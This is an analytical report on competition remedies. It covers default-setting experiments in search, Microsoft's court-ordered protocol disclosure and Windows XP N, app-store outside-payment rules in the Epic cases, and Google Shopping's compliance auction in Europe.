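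The researchers offered a second group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, with no instructions about what to do afterwards. This was as close as they could get to changing the default for people. Of this group, 81% accepted. Among those who switched, Bing still had 66% of searches after a week and 46% after two months. Asked why they had stayed with Bing, 35% of those who did said they preferred it, while 44% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

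A third group was offered money to try Bing for two weeks and then had to make an active choice. For $10, 58% switched, and a third of those kept Bing when the payments ended. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22% of the whole group's searches, including those of people who had turned the offer down, compared with 2.5% in the active-choice group. Most of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected.

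This is good evidence that people using a choice screen are comparing a product they know with one they have never used. It also helps explain why the iOS screen could double Firefox use without threatening Safari, since a screen mainly helps people already somewhat interested in an alternative.

The researchers used these results to model the US desktop search market, with Google and Bing as the only search engines, and simulated several policies. Google is the default in Chrome, and Bing is the default in Edge.

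| Simulated policy | Google's share | Gain or loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | – |
| Choice screen in Chrome only | 87.6% | +$0.09 |
| Active choice in Chrome and Edge | 89.1% | +$5.35 |
| Bing as the default in both | 48.9% | −$70.92 |
| Bing as the default, then a choice after two weeks | 72.1% | +$0.06 |

Making Bing the default in Chrome would raise its share among Chrome users from 1% today to about 47%, mostly because about 34% of users never reconsider their search engine and would all stay with Bing. Of the other 66%, about 20% prefer Bing once they have tried it, which adds about 13 percentage points (66% × 20%).

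The loss of $71 a year arises because most of the people in the first part of that sum prefer Google, some of them strongly. The researchers calculated it from the payments people wanted before they would use Bing, capped at $25 for two weeks. The calculation therefore assumes that some people put up with a loss of up to $25 every two weeks rather than spend a minute changing a setting. People who never switch back may mind less than this suggests. The calculation also leaves out any long-term benefit from stronger competition, such as better search engines or cheaper advertising.

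The last policy in the table avoids most of the harm, because people try Bing first and then choose for themselves. It would still take about 17 points from Google. The researchers acknowledge that it might be hard to implement, and no authority has tried anything like it in the cases described here. Allcott and colleagues re-estimated the model in a January 2026 revision, and the figures changed only slightly. In the revision, making Bing the default would move 39 points at a cost of $73 per user, and letting people choose after trying Bing would move 15.

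These simulations are less certain than the experiment itself. The participants took online surveys for money and were younger, better educated and better paid than American adults in general. The study did not cover phones, where switching may be harder. The researchers also have ties to both companies. Three of the five used to work at Microsoft Research, one has worked as a litigation consultant for Google, and Microsoft supplied data.

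### Would Google's data make a rival more attractive?

If people stay with Google because it gives better results, a regulator could try to improve Google's rivals instead of changing the default. Judge Mehta's order that Google share some of its search data rests partly on this idea. Allcott and colleagues estimated how much Bing would gain from Google's records of what people search for and click on.

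The study followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often people clicked on the top result as more searches came in. Because people tend to click less as a term gets older, for instance when a news story is no longer new, the study counted only the changes in clicking that came from a change in the top result.

More data improved the results, but with diminishing returns. Each doubling of past searches adds roughly the same amount, so the first thousand searches for a term help far more than the next thousand. Going from 300 to 1,900 searches raises the click-through rate, the share of searches that lead to a click on the top result, by about 1.5 percentage points. With all of Google's data, Bing's average rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

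Such a small improvement would probably not attract many users. In another part of the experiment, the researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people trying it. These people rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 points. That fall could be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with a fall of up to 9 points. When the researchers combined the two findings in their model, sharing Google's data had almost no effect on market shares.

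They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest, because it requires strong assumptions and extrapolates from new search terms to common ones. It also concerns Bing, which already has a lot of data. A search engine with a hundredth of Bing's data is between six and seven doublings behind Bing, so if every doubling helps about equally, it would gain correspondingly more from the same records.

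## Did forcing Microsoft to share technical information restore competition?

Courts can make a dominant firm share technical information as well as data. In the 2000s, American and European authorities ordered Microsoft to disclose how Windows computers communicate with servers, so that rivals could build compatible products. Rivals eventually got the information, and some used it. But they did not get usable documents on affordable terms until about 2008, and Microsoft's share of the server market kept growing.

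### What a rival needs to connect to Windows

An interoperability remedy orders a dominant firm to let rival products work with its system. Suppose an office with Windows computers wants a small company's server to store its files and control who may open them. When an employee logs in, her computer sends the server a request to confirm who she is, and the reply must follow an exact format. The rules for such messages are called a protocol. If the server puts one item in the wrong place, the computer rejects the reply and she cannot open her files, even if the server is otherwise good.

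The company therefore needs the protocol's specification, which lists every message and every valid answer. It does not need Microsoft's code, because its engineers write their own program that follows the protocol's rules. Without the specification, they have to record the traffic between Windows machines and work out the rules from that. *Ex Post Assessment of European Competition Policy* (Gore and van Rooijen, 2021), a review by an economist and a competition lawyer, reports that the European Commission found rivals had tried this at great cost and failed. The Commission also found that Microsoft could undo any success by changing the protocol.

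An order to disclose technical information is only one step toward restoring competition. The authority has to specify which protocols the order covers, Microsoft's engineers have to document them, and an independent tester has to find what the documents leave out. The price must be low enough for a small competitor to make a profit. A single payment of €10,000 need not affect what that company charges, but a royalty on each copy pushes its prices up. Royalties are an even bigger problem for free software, because anyone may copy it without paying or reporting the copy. A company still has to take a licence, finish a product and find customers.

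### The American judgment of 2002

The US case, which began in 1998, was about middleware, meaning programs that run on top of an operating system and that developers can build applications on. The main examples were Netscape's web browser and Sun's Java. Applications built on either could run on any operating system that supported it, which might have made Windows easier to replace. The courts found that Microsoft had unlawfully protected Windows by obstructing both.

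After the appeals court overturned the breakup, Microsoft and the Justice Department agreed on rules of conduct. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) made them binding on 12 November 2002. Several protected computer makers. Microsoft could not retaliate against a manufacturer for shipping rival software, and it had to license Windows to the largest manufacturers on uniform terms. It also had to let manufacturers add rival programs to the desktop, hide Microsoft's own and change the defaults.

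Another rule required Microsoft to license, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, the protocols that Windows computers used to communicate with its servers. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly expected that applications on rival servers would come to compete strongly with Windows. Internet News reported in *Court Touts Microsoft's Settlement Compliance* that Microsoft had identified more than 100 protocols.

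The five-year judgment lasted eight and a half years because Microsoft's technical documents were so poor. In May 2006, Judge Kollar-Kotelly agreed to extend the protocol programme until at least November 2009, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Judge Agrees to Extend Microsoft Oversight* (2006). She later kept most of the other rules in force until the same date because of "extreme and unforeseen delay" in producing usable documentation. The U.S. Department of Justice then asked for at least 18 more months.

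According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2011), the technical committee still had 6,018 open complaints about the documents at the end of 2010, many filed just before its deadline for new ones. More than 400 Microsoft employees and contractors were working on the documentation, and the committee took over one part of it to speed up the work. The report concludes that the documents were at last good enough. The judgment expired on 12 May 2011.

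Few companies had built the kind of product the judge wanted. By August 2007, 29 had taken licences and 13 were shipping products, but nine of those 13 described their products as complements to Windows servers, according to a report to the court by the California Group (2007). This group of six states and the District of Columbia considered the judgment a failure. By April 2011, there were 49 licensees, 24 of them shipping products.

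### The European decision of 2004

On 24 March 2004, the European Commission found that Microsoft had been withholding protocol information from makers of rival work group servers since October 1998. These servers handle files, printing and log-ins for an office. The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to supply complete and accurate specifications to any company that wanted to develop such a server. It required reasonable and non-discriminatory terms but did not set a price.

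Microsoft complied late on both the documents and the price. In July 2006, the Commission fined it €280.5 million because the specifications were still incomplete. Microsoft first asked for 2.98% of a licensee's product revenue for the information alone. In October 2007, a month after the EU's General Court upheld the decision, Microsoft replaced this royalty with a single payment of €10,000. The Commission fined it another €899 million in 2008 for the earlier prices, and the court reduced that fine to €860 million in 2012. The two penalties for disobeying the order came to €1.14 billion, more than twice the fine for the original infringement.

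A price in the original order might have avoided much of this, but the Commission had no market price to copy, and supplying the information to one more company costs almost nothing. The more practical lesson is to provide a quicker way to settle disputes. The commitments the Commission accepted from Microsoft in 2025 over its workplace app Teams included fast-track arbitration for complaints that a trustee could not resolve, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*.

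While its appeal was running, Microsoft settled with two companies that had wanted the information: Sun, which had made the original complaint, and Novell, which received $536 million. It also settled with a trade association that represented several rivals. The first European licensee, Quest Software, was a long-standing Microsoft partner whose product ran on top of Microsoft's system. As of 2008, no company had taken a licence for a competing product, according to *The Microsoft cases*, a set of slides by van Rooijen and Gore on the same review.

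The main exception was Samba, a free software project that lets servers running other systems share files and printers with Windows computers. In December 2007, a non-profit organisation paid the €10,000 on behalf of free software developers, who had to keep Microsoft's documents confidential but could publish the programs they wrote using them. Two months later, Microsoft made its protocol documents free to everyone. In December 2012, Samba released the first free software compatible with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing user accounts across a network. Samba's developers credited Microsoft's documentation and tests by its engineers.

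Samba's 2012 release is the clearest sign that disclosure achieved something, though it came almost nine years after the decision. It also suggests that Microsoft was wrong to cite Samba during the investigation as proof that rivals could manage without its documents.

Van Rooijen and Gore report that about 50 firms eventually took licences and about 90 commercial products used the protocols. Both figures come from David Heiner, a Microsoft lawyer. The firms may be largely the same companies as the 49 American licensees, since the two programmes overlapped, so it is hard to tell which order led to these results.

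In the server market, Microsoft's position grew stronger. Gore and van Rooijen give these worldwide shares of revenue from servers costing less than $25,000, a category that includes some machines other than work group servers:

| Operating system | 2002 | 2009 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 59.7% | 68.1% | 72.1% |
| Linux | 10.4% | 22.0% | 13.6% |
| Unix | 19.1% | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| NetWare (Novell) | 9.1% | 0.3% | – |

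Linux gained more market share than Windows between 2002 and 2009, and both took share from older systems. But Linux was also much cheaper than its rivals, and nobody has estimated how it would have done without the orders requiring Microsoft to share technical information. The 2019 figures come from a different source, so the apparent fall in Linux's share after 2009 may not be real.

Van Rooijen and Gore conclude that the remedy ultimately achieved its interoperability objectives, because a high market share can mean that customers prefer the product. The 2025 EU evaluation's rating of "partly effective" seems fairer, because by the time the information was cheap and usable, NetWare, the leading file and print system of the mid-1990s, had almost disappeared.

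### Windows without Media Player

The 2004 decision also covered Windows Media Player, which came with every copy of Windows. Publishers of music and video had good reason to use Microsoft's format because every Windows user could play it, and that gave users less reason to install another player. The Commission ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without Media Player. Microsoft sold it as Windows XP N at the same price as the full version, which the order allowed.

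In the nine months to April 2006, Microsoft sold 1,787 copies of XP N in Europe and 35.5 million of ordinary XP, a ratio of about one to 20,000. Shops and distributors bought all the XP N copies, and no computer maker ordered any. *A Critical Appraisal of Remedies in the E.U. Microsoft Cases* (Economides and Lianos, 2010) calls XP N a commercial failure, which is consistent with the EU evaluation's finding that this part of the order had no effect.

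The order met the legal objection that customers could not get Windows without Media Player. But the player's advantage came from being on almost every computer, and few people would pay the same price for XP N, the version without it. The Commission could have required a discount on XP N, but then it would have had to decide how much the player was worth. During settlement talks, Microsoft had suggested including three rival players in Windows, which would have shown users alternatives, much as the browser screen later did.

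Media Player's share of people using streaming players still fell from 48% in January 2005 to 37% four years later, while Apple's iTunes grew quickly. Computer makers in Europe installed an average of 1.4 rival players on their machines in 2004 and 3.2 in 2006.

In an earlier paper, *The Quest for Appropriate Remedies in the Microsoft Antitrust EU Cases* (2009), Economides and Lianos describe a disagreement over whether such failures point to a weak remedy or a weak case. The growth of rival media players suggests a weak case, but not conclusively, because American rules may have given those players some of the help that the European order failed to provide. The American judgment protected computer makers that installed rival players, and many of them also sold in Europe.

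### Did the case make room for Google, Firefox and smartphones?

When the American judgment expired, the U.S. Department of Justice credited it with much more than better server documentation, saying in *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) that it had helped create the conditions in which cloud services and mobile devices could challenge Windows. Others go further and argue that, without the case, Microsoft would have crushed Google as it had Netscape. Microsoft had the means to do so, since most people reached Google through its browser.

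Firefox, which looks like the best example of restored competition, grew without much help from computer makers, the sales channel that the judgment was meant to open. Rival browsers, mainly Firefox, went from 3.4% of users in 2002 to 17.0% in 2006, according to Iansiti, an expert for Microsoft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Review of the Final Judgments by the United States and New York Group* (2007) counted Firefox among the signs of success, along with iTunes, web-based email and Dell's decision to sell computers with Linux. But in 2005, a government lawyer had told the judge, "I wouldn't want to credit the final judgment" for Internet Explorer's slight decline. The California Group knew of no major computer maker that had used its new freedom to make another browser the default.

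Google used the oversight to challenge Microsoft. In 2006, it complained that the new Internet Explorer steered people to Microsoft's search engine, but the Justice Department took no action. In 2007, after another complaint from Google, Microsoft agreed to change the desktop search in Windows Vista. But Google's search engine was already more popular than Microsoft's by then, so these disputes cannot explain how it got ahead.

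There is some evidence that the case restrained Microsoft. The California Group, which criticized the judgment, accepted that five years of scrutiny may have constrained the company. But it also said that Microsoft had abandoned most, if not all, of the banned practices after they came under attack at trial and before the judgment. If so, the lawsuit probably did more than the remedy to change Microsoft's behavior.

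Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said in 2019 that without the antitrust case, the company would have focused more on its phone software and people would now be using that instead of Android. Gates had an obvious reason to blame the case for a failed product. Even if he was right, the case had this effect by distracting Microsoft, which almost any long lawsuit could have done, whatever the remedy.

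Windows' share of personal computers barely fell. Among those with Intel-compatible processors, it was 93% in 1991 and 92% in 2006. The share had been 96% in 2005, but it dropped when Apple switched to Intel processors and its computers entered the count. The Justice Department argued that the judgment was meant to protect new middleware, not to reduce this share, because no court had found that Microsoft acquired its monopoly illegally. But the California Group found that no middleware since Netscape and Java had threatened Windows to the same degree, so a rule protecting such challengers could do little.

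The serious challenge came from smartphones, whose makers did not need Windows and had little to fear from Microsoft's contracts with computer makers. Microsoft could still have hurt Apple by making iTunes work badly on Windows, because owners of early iPhones had to set them up through iTunes, often on a Windows computer. That does not show that Microsoft would have done so without the judgment.

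Microsoft's internal records would be more useful than a comparison between countries, which would help little because Microsoft sold Windows worldwide through many of the same manufacturers. If managers planned to block Google or punish a manufacturer for installing Firefox, and dropped the plan because the judgment prohibited it, the remedy worked. If they dropped it because they feared another lawsuit, a large fine might have worked just as well. If nobody made such plans, Google and Firefox may not have needed protection.

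Microsoft's contracts with computer makers after the judgment expired in May 2011 could also help show whether the judgment had restrained the company. Tougher terms soon after it expired would suggest that it had. Unchanged terms would be harder to interpret, because by then Microsoft also faced competition from phones. Data on how people got Firefox would help too. Copies installed by computer makers would suggest that the judgment helped Firefox, but downloads would not, unless Microsoft would otherwise have interfered with them.

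## What happened when app stores were ordered to allow outside payments?

The European order against Microsoft set no price for the technical information, and Microsoft's royalties kept rivals away for years. Orders against app stores also left the fee unspecified. Authorities in several countries required Apple or Google to let app developers take payments outside the store, and the companies allowed it but charged nearly their full commission on those payments. In the United States, hardly any developers used Apple's outside-payment option until a judge banned the fee.

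### How an outside payment can save nothing

When someone buys a subscription or extra game lives in an iPhone app, Apple charges the customer through its own payment system, keeps a commission and passes the rest to the developer. The standard commission is 30%, or 15% for developers earning less than $1 million a year. Google has charged similar rates in its Play Store for Android phones. Neither company takes a commission on physical goods or services, such as a taxi ride booked in an app.

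Apple long had an anti-steering rule, which barred developers from using their apps to tell users about cheaper ways to pay elsewhere, such as on the developers' own websites.

Suppose an item in a game sells for $10. Apple keeps $3 and the developer gets $7. If the developer could send the buyer to its website, it would pay about 3% to process the card and keep $9.70. It could cut the price to $8 and still keep $7.76, so both the developer and the customer would gain.

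If a court orders Apple to allow the link and Apple charges 27% on purchases made through it, the developer pays Apple $2.70 of a $10 purchase and the card processor 30 cents. That leaves $7.00, the same as before the order. The developer also has to run a checkout page and handle refunds, and some buyers will give up on the way to the website, so a sensible developer will not use the link.

### The Netherlands and South Korea

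The Dutch competition authority, ACM, ordered Apple in August 2021 to let dating apps in the Netherlands use other payment systems. Apple at first required developers to build a separate version of their app for the Dutch market, and set a 27% commission on outside payments. ACM considered the conditions unreasonable and charged Apple €5 million a week until the penalties reached their €50 million limit in March 2022. Apple then dropped the separate-app requirement and relaxed other conditions but kept the 27% commission, and ACM accepted the result in June 2022. A Dutch court upheld ACM's decision in 2025.

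In August 2021, South Korea's parliament passed a law barring large app stores from forcing developers to use the store's own payment system. Google responded by cutting its standard commission from 30% to 26% when a developer used another system, and Apple also set a 26% rate. If card processing took 3%, a developer who switched would have gained 10 cents on a $10 sale, before any other costs. In October 2023, the Korean regulator proposed fines totaling 68 billion won (about $50 million) for the two companies, but two years later it had still not imposed them.

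Neither country seems to have published a count of the developers who switched to outside payments, but the fees gave developers little reason to switch. The Korean case shows that a rule set in advance can leave room for such fees, just as a remedy imposed afterward can.

### Epic's injunction and Apple's 27% link

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, deliberately broke Apple's rules in August 2020 by adding its own payment option to the game. It charged $7.99 for a pack of in-game currency that cost $9.99 through Apple. Apple removed the game, and Epic sued.

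In September 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims but held that Apple's anti-steering rule violated California's unfair competition law because it kept information from consumers. She ordered Apple to let developers across the United States include buttons and links to other ways of paying, but the order did not mention commissions.

The order took effect in January 2024, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the first round of appeals. Apple allowed links but charged 27% on anything a user bought within seven days of tapping one, as Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) recounts. The rate was 12% for small developers and for subscriptions after the first year. At either rate, developers saved nothing once they had paid about 3% for card processing. Apple also controlled the link's placement and appearance,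 and showed users a full-screen warning before they left the app.

By May 2024, 34 of about 136,000 developers, or one in 4,000, had applied to use links to outside payment options. Half of the 34 had not been selling anything through Apple's payment system.

Epic asked the judge to hold Apple in contempt for disobeying her order. Apple's internal documents badly hurt its case. They showed that Phil Schiller, who oversaw the App Store, had argued against charging a commission on links, and that Tim Cook, the chief executive, had sided with the finance team that wanted one. An employee drafting the warning screen had remarked that "external website" sounded scary, so the executives would love it. Apple had presented a consultant's valuation of its technology as the basis for the 27% commission, but it had settled on the main terms months before it had the valuation.

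On 30 April 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in wilful contempt. She concluded that Apple had knowingly set a commission rate that made the alternatives uneconomic, and she barred it from charging any commission on linked purchases. She also asked federal prosecutors to consider criminal contempt charges against Apple and a finance executive who, she found, had lied under oath.

### What developers did once links were free

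Apple changed its American rules the next day. Within about a week, Spotify and Amazon's Kindle app had added links to their own websites, and *Fortnite* returned to the American App Store later in May. Developers could now design the links themselves (MacRumors, *Apple Wins Ability to Charge Fees on External Payment Links*, 2025).

These companies changed their behaviour so soon after the price changed that the fee and the design rules must have held them back. It is harder to say how many smaller developers followed, because they no longer have to apply to Apple before adding a link, so there is no list of applicants to compare with the earlier 34.

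Even a free link is not worthwhile for every developer. Paying inside the app takes a tap and a glance at the phone, while a website may ask for a card number. RevenueCat, which manages subscriptions for apps, found in a 2025 test with the audio-story app Dipsea that people sent to the web completed their purchases less often. The table shows how many buyers a developer could lose on a $10 purchase before the link earned it less than Apple's own system, assuming that processing costs 3% and that buyers who give up on the website buy nothing.

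| Apple's fee on linked purchases | Developer keeps | Gain over paying in the app | Buyers it can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% (from January 2024) | $7.00 | $0.00 | None |
| 15% (Apple's proposal of August 2026) | $8.20 | $1.20 | 15% |
| 0% (since May 2025) | $9.70 | $2.70 | 28% |

Developers have less to gain from outside payments on small purchases, because card processors usually add a fixed charge. At a common American rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, processing takes 44 cents of a $4.99 purchase, or about 9%. A small developer that keeps $4.24 of that sale inside the app would keep $4.55 through an outside link if Apple charged no commission, but only $4.30 if Apple charged the 5% it has proposed for small developers.

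Most developers must also keep offering Apple's payment system for the same digital goods, so the outside payment link competes with a familiar button next to it. As with defaults in browsers and search, many users will choose the effortless option unless the developer offers a discount.

### What may Apple charge for its technology?

Apple appealed, and on 11 December 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but not the permanent ban on commissions. The court agreed that the 27% fee had a "prohibitive effect", according to Subscription Insider's *Apple Proposes 15% Year-One Link-Out Fee, 10% on Subscription Renewals*. Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Largely Upholds Ruling in Epic v. Apple* reports that the court also upheld the judge's decisions on the warning screens and on Apple's refusal to let links carry information about the user. But it found that a permanent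 ban on any fee went too far, because the sanction was supposed to secure obedience, not to punish.

One of Apple's two main arguments for a fee is security. Apple says that it reviews apps and handles payments, refunds and parental controls, and that it cannot protect people from fraud on other websites. The courts accepted that Apple may have a legitimate interest in security, but not that this justified deterring people from leaving the app. Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed a neutral notice in place of Apple's warning. The Ninth Circuit held that Apple should receive nothing for the security and privacy features it offers for external links, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

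The other argument is that Apple should be paid for its technology. Without a commission, a developer that gives its app away and sells everything on the web would use Apple's software tools and reach Apple's customers for $99 a year. In its August 2026 court filing, Apple said that the $99 is meant to prevent fraud, not to pay for the technology, and that a commission on revenue gives it a reason to keep investing (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Apple Proposes 15% External Purchase Fee*).

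This argument has some merit, and the Ninth Circuit agreed that Apple is entitled to "some compensation" for intellectual property used directly in linked purchases. But the court noted that most of that property is already used for purchases inside the app. Developers quoted by Tsai add that free, ad-funded apps use the same tools without paying a commission, and that iPhone buyers have already paid for much of the technology. The argument would be stronger if Apple charged everyone who used its tools, but it collects mainly from developers who sell digital goods.

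The appeals court left the rate to Judge Gonzalez Rogers, and Apple cannot charge a fee until she approves one. In August 2026, Apple proposed 15% for standard apps, 10% for subscription renewals and certain partner programmes, and 5% for small developers. Apple acknowledged that the fee would be zero if it covered only the direct cost of handling links. Epic says the fee should be zero.

Apple offers expert evidence that the developers who account for most of the App Store's revenue could link out profitably at the proposed rates, according to MLex's *Apple proposes 5% to 15% commissions on US linked-out app purchases* (2026). That may be true, but the margin is thin. Tsai, a software developer, points out that 15% is almost twice what Apple says other companies charge for a complete payment service. If such a service costs about 8%, a developer would keep $7.70 of a $10 sale, and linking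 out would no longer earn more than in-app purchases once it lost 9% of buyers.

### The Supreme Court and the "spirit" of an order

The Supreme Court agreed on 30 June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal against the contempt finding and scheduled argument for 11 January 2027. The justices will decide whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the spirit of an order whose text did not mention the conduct, not whether the 27% commission was fair.

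Apple argues that it did what the order's text required, because it allowed links. This is a serious argument, since a company facing heavy sanctions should be able to read an order and know what it forbids. The reply is that no judge can list in advance every way to defeat an order, and a company ordered to allow links should know that it may not charge a fee that cancels the benefit of using them. The reply is unusually strong here because Apple's internal documents show that the company understood the effect of the fee. In November 2026, 32 states and the District of Columbia urged the court to uphold the finding, as did Spotify and Microsoft (Levytam, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, 2026).

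Apple had also asked the court to limit the order to Epic. In the petition, quoted in Tsai's *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review Epic Ruling* (2026), Apple argued that companies such as Spotify should not benefit because Epic had not sued on behalf of other developers. The justices did not take up that question.

If Apple wins, it must still allow links, but the sanctions that brought the fee to zero would end, and it could try to charge close to the old rates. Judges in later cases would then have to anticipate fees, warnings and link designs before writing their orders. A catch-all clause like the European Commission's might not help in an American court that insisted on precise wording.

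### Two European fines and a new set of fees

The European Commission has penalized Apple twice for its anti-steering rules, under different laws. In March 2024, it fined Apple €1.8 billion under Article 102 for preventing music apps from telling users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere, and ordered it to stop. Apple then allowed music apps to link to their websites but wanted a commission of up to 27% on the resulting sales. Spotify chose to show its prices in the app without a link, so users had to find the website themselves.

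In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple again, this time €500 million under the Digital Markets Act. The Act requires gatekeepers to let developers steer customers to other offers without charging the developers for it. The Commission accepted that Apple could charge a fee for first bringing a developer a customer, but it objected to fees beyond that and to restrictions on what developers could tell users.

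Apple appealed, but in June 2025 it also announced new terms for links in the EU. Developers could promote offers more freely, and there were three fees: 2% for bringing in a new customer, 5% or 13% for store services (depending on how many the developer wanted), and 5% for Apple's technology. A standard developer would pay between 12% and 20% in total. After card processing, it would keep between $7.70 and $8.50 of a $10 sale, which is more than $7.00 but well below the $9.70 an American developer keeps.

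### Google's Play Store after Epic v. Google

Epic also sued Google, and won that case on antitrust grounds. In December 2023, a jury found that Google had illegally monopolised the distribution of Android apps and the payments made in them. Judge James Donato's order of October 2024 went much further than the one against Apple. It required Google to let developers use other payment systems and tell users about them, and to help rival app stores, including by carrying them in the Play Store.

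An appeals court upheld the order in July 2025, and Google changed its American payment rules that October. It soon published link fees of 10% for subscriptions and 20% for other digital purchases made within 24 hours, plus $2.85 for each app or $3.65 for each game that a user installed through a link. Apple cites these charges to defend its own proposed rates, which it says are lower, according to MacRumors' *Apple Wants to Charge Developers Up to 15 Percent for Linking Outside* (2026).

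The bigger change was in Google's general prices. In November 2025, Google and Epic proposed a settlement that would cap most fees at 9% or 20%. In March 2026, Google announced that it would cut its standard commission from 30% to 20% and charge a separate 5% to developers who used its payment system in the United States and Europe. A developer that stayed with Google's payment system would therefore pay 25% instead of 30%, and one that processed its own payments at a cost of 3% would save only two percentage points more.

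Developers may care less about the right to use another payment system than about a lower commission. Google agreed to cut its commission while under an order to help rival app stores, which threatened far more of its revenue than links to outside payment systems did. Pressure from regulators elsewhere may also have contributed.

### Did customers pay less?

The largest measurement so far comes from a November 2025 study that Apple paid for. The consultancy Analysis Group examined developers in the EU who had moved to Apple's alternative terms, which cut their commissions by about ten percentage points on average. For about nine in ten products, prices stayed the same or rose over the next three months. Developers saved about €20 million in commissions, most of which went to companies based outside the EU. Apple presented this as proof that the Digital Markets Act had not helped consumers.

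The result is plausible whoever paid for it, because economic theory predicts something similar. One more copy of a digital item costs almost nothing to supply, so a developer wants the price that brings in the most revenue, whatever percentage Apple takes. Suppose a game can sell 1,000 items at $10 or 1,100 at $8. The higher price brings in $10,000 and the lower price $8,800. After a 30% commission, the developer keeps $7,000 at the higher price and $6,160 at the lower one. The higher price earns the developer more with or without the commission, so cutting the commission gives the developer no reason to lower the price.

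But the study looked at lower commissions, and steering works differently. A developer that can tell users about its website has a reason to charge less there, because it avoids the commission on each customer who switches. Epic's 2020 discount worked this way. YouTube has charged $18.99 a month for Premium through its iPhone app and $13.99 on the web, but only customers who know about the lower price can benefit from it.

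Lower commissions could also benefit users later if higher earnings lead developers to make more or better apps, but three months is too short to see that. The most useful study of steering itself would compare web and in-app prices for the same American apps before and after May 2025, and measure the share of customers who paid each price. No such independent study seems to have appeared yet.

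## Did ordering Google to treat rivals equally help them?

App developers could send customers to their own websites, but price-comparison sites and advertising exchanges could not bypass Google because they relied on it to reach customers. Competition authorities therefore told Google to treat these rivals and its own services equally.

In online shopping, the order brought rivals many clicks but very few visitors. A Swedish court held in July 2026 that Google's abuse had never ended. In advertising, Google's promises to the French authority seem to have achieved little. An American judge imposed broader duties in September 2026 but refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange.

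### How rivals got into the shopping box

A comparison site such as Idealo, Kelkoo or PriceRunner shows what different shops charge for the same product. Shops pay the site for the customers it sends them, and many of those customers find the site through Google.

In June 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own comparison service. Google had displayed its service in a box with pictures and prices at the top of the search results, while rivals appeared only as ordinary links, often several pages down. The Commission ordered Google to treat rivals no less favourably than itself on its results pages, but let the company decide how.

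Google split its shopping service in two, as the law firm Hausfeld's *Antitrust remedies in digital markets* explains. One unit kept running the shopping box, and the other, Google Shopping Europe, had to bid against other comparison sites for places in it.

Suppose a shop pays a comparison site 50 cents for each click on its ad, and the site wins a place in the box by bidding 45 cents. A shopper who clicks the ad goes straight to the shop, and the comparison site keeps 5 cents. She visits the comparison site only if she clicks a small link with its name below the ad.

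If Google Shopping Europe wins with the same bid, the 45 cents stay within Google. Hoppner (2020) argues in *Google's (Non-) Compliance with the EU Shopping Decision* that Google's unit therefore does not need to make a profit and can push up the price for everyone else. Google says its unit competes on the same terms as other bidders.

### Clicks without visitors

Google defends the auction by citing how many companies use it. McSherry, in *Supporting a dynamic online shopping industry in Europe*, reports that more than 700 groups of comparison services place ads in the box and have won billions of clicks. In 2024, those ads led to about 1.5 billion sales for European shops. McSherry, who runs Google's shopping partnerships in the region, adds that the Commission has monitored the system from the start and would have acted if it were not working.

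Hoppner, then a partner at Hausfeld, collected data from 25 comparison sites active in 21 countries. He points out that only 1% of users clicked on the links to a comparison site. In September 2020, 47% of clicks on the ads in the box went to companies other than Google. Of every 1,000 clicks in the box, then, about 470 were on rivals' ads, but only about five led to a rival's website.

Google's figures are compatible with this, because they count ads and sales rather than visitors. Truth on the Market's *Case closed* (2021) quotes Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, drawing the same distinction. She accepted that rivals were appearing in the box and that shops might be getting more clicks, but she still saw little traffic for viable competitors.

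The number of bidders is also a poor guide to how many rivals survived. Most bidders are marketing agencies that offer comparison shopping in name only, according to the trade publication MediaPost, and many started after the 2017 fine. An agency can do well buying ads for shops without giving shoppers another place to compare prices.

The 25 sites in Hoppner's study sent more shoppers to retailers through the box, but the rising cost of winning places in it kept their profits low. They got no more visitors from Google's ordinary search results, even though online shopping was growing. Their profitability halved in the three years after the change, according to Competition Policy International's *EU Rivals Accuse Google Shopping Of Not Playing Fair*.

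These results call for some caution because the sites supplied their own data and wanted to show that the remedy had failed. Hoppner also did not compare the sites with similar businesses that the remedy did not affect. The sites may also have lost money because shoppers went straight to Amazon. The 1% and 47% figures are more reliable because they came from Google.

In an earlier complaint, reported by Search Engine Land, Kelkoo's chief executive said the company's revenue from general search traffic had fallen by 62% in 2017. This is weaker evidence because Google introduced the auction only that autumn, so the auction cannot explain most of the decline.

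The two sides also disagree about what Google's comparison service is. If it is Google Shopping Europe, the auction gives that unit and its rivals the same access to the box. Hoppner argues that the box itself is the service, because people use it to compare products and prices. On that view, Google still favours its own service, since rivals may not put their own boxes on the results page and can only become customers of Google's service.

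### Two rulings in July 2026

On 1 July 2026, Stockholm's Patent and Market Court largely agreed with the critics. It ordered Google to pay about €1.3 billion before interest to Klarna, the payments company that owns PriceRunner. Because PriceRunner had claimed losses up to the end of 2023 (Brick Court Chambers, *Klarna awarded some $2 billion for Google Shopping abuse*, 2026), the judges had to decide whether the auction had ended the abuse. They held that it had not, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

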